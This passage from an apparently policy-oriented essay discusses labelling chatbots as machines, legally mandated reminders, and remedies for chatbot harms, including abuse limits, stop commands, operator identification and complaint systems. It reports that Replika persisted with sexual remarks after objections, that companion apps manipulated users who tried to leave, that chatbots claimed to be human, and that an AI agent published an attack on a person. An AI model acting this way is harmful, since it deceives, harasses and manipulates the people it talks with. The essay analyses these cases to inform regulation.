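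Labels can also reduce cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when participants didn't know they were playing with a bot. Playing with a cooperative bot for longer didn't remove the bias against it. In the later experiments on spillovers, the bot label also made people less cooperative with the next human they met.

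It is unclear how general this drawback is, since Zhou and colleagues found almost no such difference across economic games. The drawback also comes mainly from labelling helpful machines. People were more forgiving of a labelled bot that kept betraying them, so labelling a hostile machine might prevent some retaliation.

Hiding that a speaker is a machine to get more cooperation would be hard to justify. People may have good reasons to treat a machine differently, for example because it has no use for the money they would give up, and a company that conceals its bot takes that choice away from them. Hiding the machine to make its comfort more effective would also be hard to justify. Sympathetic messages help more when people think a human wrote them, but a user who later finds out that their confidant was a program could feel worse than if they had known from the start.

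### Reminders for people who already know

A second notice gives no new information to somebody who read the first, so recurring reminders need a different justification. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes a justification from Alex Bores, a New York legislator. Bores accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, but says they start to treat it like a human and develop feelings for it, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". His argument is close to Nass and Moon's theory of mindlessness.

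Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argue that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot may fail or backfire. Their opinion paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026 and is summarised in University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know they're talking to a machine. People may confide in a chatbot because they think it won't judge or tease them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder intended to weaken their attachment might strengthen it.

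Their main worry is that the notices could distress users. Someone who feels that a chatbot is their only support may feel more alone when reminded that nobody is there. Campos-Castillo warns that, in the most extreme case, a reminder that the companion doesn't exist in this world could encourage a user to consider suicide. One young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot.

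The first argument is well supported and agrees with what Replika's users reported. The claim that reminders increase attachment is more speculative. If users confide in a chatbot because they already know it isn't human, telling them again shouldn't make them confide much more. The distress is plausible, but the paper draws on related research, not a trial of reminders, so it can't show how many people reminders upset or how badly. According to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

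Reminding users that a chatbot is not human could have opposite effects depending on how the chatbot has been behaving. The reminder could distress someone who sees the chatbot as a friend, but it may comfort someone the chatbot has been bullying. Reminders on a fixed schedule will mostly reach people during friendly conversations, because most conversations are friendly. So if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right about the distress, these reminders will cause it often and can relieve the hurt of an insult only rarely.

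The required notices also come at the wrong time. If a chatbot insults someone ten minutes after the opening notice, that person won't see another for almost three hours, and most people will have stopped chatting by then. A company could instead show a notice straight after a hostile message, explaining that a program produced the message and that it isn't anyone's opinion of the user. This would be worth testing, but the company's software would have to recognise hostile messages, and software that can do that can usually block them.

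The case for reminders is stronger when users are unsure what they are talking to, as some Replika users were. A notice from the company, displayed outside the conversation, could contradict a chatbot's claim to be human. It might also help young children and people who return to a conversation after a long break. Tobey and colleagues point out that Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, deals with the source of the problem by requiring companies to stop chatbots from telling any user that they are human.

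New York requires companion apps to remind adults every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and California doesn't. Researchers could measure the effect of these reminders by comparing adults who use the same app in the two states, before and after New York's law took effect. They would need the company's records, and the comparison would fail if the company showed the reminders to everyone. They would also need a lot of users, because very long sessions are rare. Randomly assigning people to different reminders would be more reliable, and companies often test changes to their apps this way.

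### Two conclusions that don't follow

Even if knowing that the speaker is a machine does little to reduce hurt, disclosure serves other purposes. People still need to know whether they are falling in love with a person, whether a customer praising a product is real, and whether a thousand angry messages came from a thousand people. A D of zero for exclusion from a ball game has no bearing on these needs. Disclosure can also help targets of hostility decide what to do. For example, someone who knows that a hostile message came from a machine can complain to a software company instead of looking for an enemy at work.

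Even if labels soften the hurt, rules about conduct are still necessary. With a D of 0.36, 64% of the hurt remains. If harm simply adds up from one message to the next, a machine has to produce only 56% more hostile messages than a person to do as much total harm, since 1/0.64 is about 1.56. A program can easily exceed that. D is also an average that includes people whom the label doesn't help at all, and it doesn't count the harm a public attack does through its effect on other readers.

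Disclosure would be dangerous as a general defence. SB 1001 lets people avoid liability under that law by disclosing a bot, which is reasonable because the law targets a form of deception. A harassment law with the same exemption would let companies use bots to harass people as long as they disclosed the bots first. California avoids this problem for companion chatbots because SB 243 and Adam's Law both state that their duties add to those under other laws, so a company that gives the notice must still comply with those laws.

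The case against conduct rules has to rest on their own drawbacks, which are real. Some participants in Leiden enjoyed arguing with a rude chatbot. Writers may want a cruel character, and a student may want blunt criticism of an essay. A ban on everything that could hurt someone would make chatbots worse for all of them. But these people asked for the harshness, or at least accepted it, so a rule could allow it in such cases and still forbid abuse that nobody requested.

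### Measures that address other harms

| Measure | What it could reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on abusive output | Hurt from insults, threats and sexual harassment, whatever people believe about the speaker | Attacks by people who run their own models and ignore the limits |
| A stop command that works | Harassment that continues after an objection | The first offence, and anything published to others |
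| Identification of the operator | Uncertainty about who is behind an attack, and the operator's impunity | The hurt of reading it |
| Complaint and removal | Repetition, and some damage to reputation | Harm done before anybody acts |

Limits on abusive output work whatever D turns out to be. They are also feasible, because companies already have a lot of control over how their chatbots behave. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they manipulated users who were leaving. A regulator could run standard test conversations and set a maximum rate for unrequested abuse. Threats and statements encouraging suicide would be the easiest to define, and belittling remarks the hardest, since the same sentence can be an insult or honest feedback.

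Adam's Law provides some of the means to do this. Companies that let children use a companion must assess its risk of severe emotional harm before releasing it and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. Independent auditors will check their work, but the first audits aren't due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialised companion apps. In the meantime, prosecutors can seek penalties from these companies of up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over emotional harm only if it amounts to serious distress.

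A working stop command is a more modest requirement and would avoid most arguments about definitions. Once a user has asked for no more sexual remarks, nobody has to decide whether such remarks are offensive in general. Persistence after an objection was the most common specific complaint about sexual harassment by Replika. The command should operate outside the language model, for instance as a button that blocks a topic or ends the conversation, because a model that has continued after several uses of "no" may also continue after "stop". Auditors could test the command by issuing it a few hundred times and counting the failures. Adam's Law already comes close to this by requiring companies to try to prevent chatbots from discouraging children who want to take a break, but adults in California have no equivalent protection.

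Neither measure would have done much for Scott Shambaugh, because the agent's operator was running free software and there was no conversation for Shambaugh to stop. It would have been most useful for him to know who the operator was, but none of the disclosure rules above would have revealed that. A platform could require anyone who connects an AI agent to register verified contact details, which it would release only after a serious complaint. This would make operators easier to hold responsible while letting them stay anonymous to the public. It wouldn't make the article hurt less. A target who learned that the operator was a stalker might be more frightened, though the police would also have someone to investigate.

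Identification would also be hard to enforce. An operator can lie, use a platform in another country or publish on a private website. The EU's marking rule could make AI-written messages easier to filter out, but a determined harasser will choose a model that doesn't add the mark. Both measures would work better against careless operators than malicious ones. They may still be worthwhile, since the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh was, by their own account, careless.

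Complaint and removal rules apply after an incident. New York's attorney general must run a website for complaints under the new rules for minors. In California, companies that let children use a companion must accept reports from third parties from July 2027, so a teacher or friend could report an incident. The state's attorney general must set up a separate public reporting system by 2028. California already requires social media platforms to let anyone report cyberbullying of minors, including people without an account. A child should be able to use that system whether a person or a program wrote the post.

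Removal helps most when it is fast, because readers can't easily forget an accusation they have already believed. But a fast procedure is also easy to abuse. The pay gap bot embarrassed companies by publishing accurate figures, and any of them might have wanted its posts taken down. If platforms removed posts more readily because a machine had written them, they would remove the bot's accurate posts along with the harassment. A platform therefore has to judge whether a post is false, threatening or abusive, which it can't tell just from knowing that a machine wrote it.
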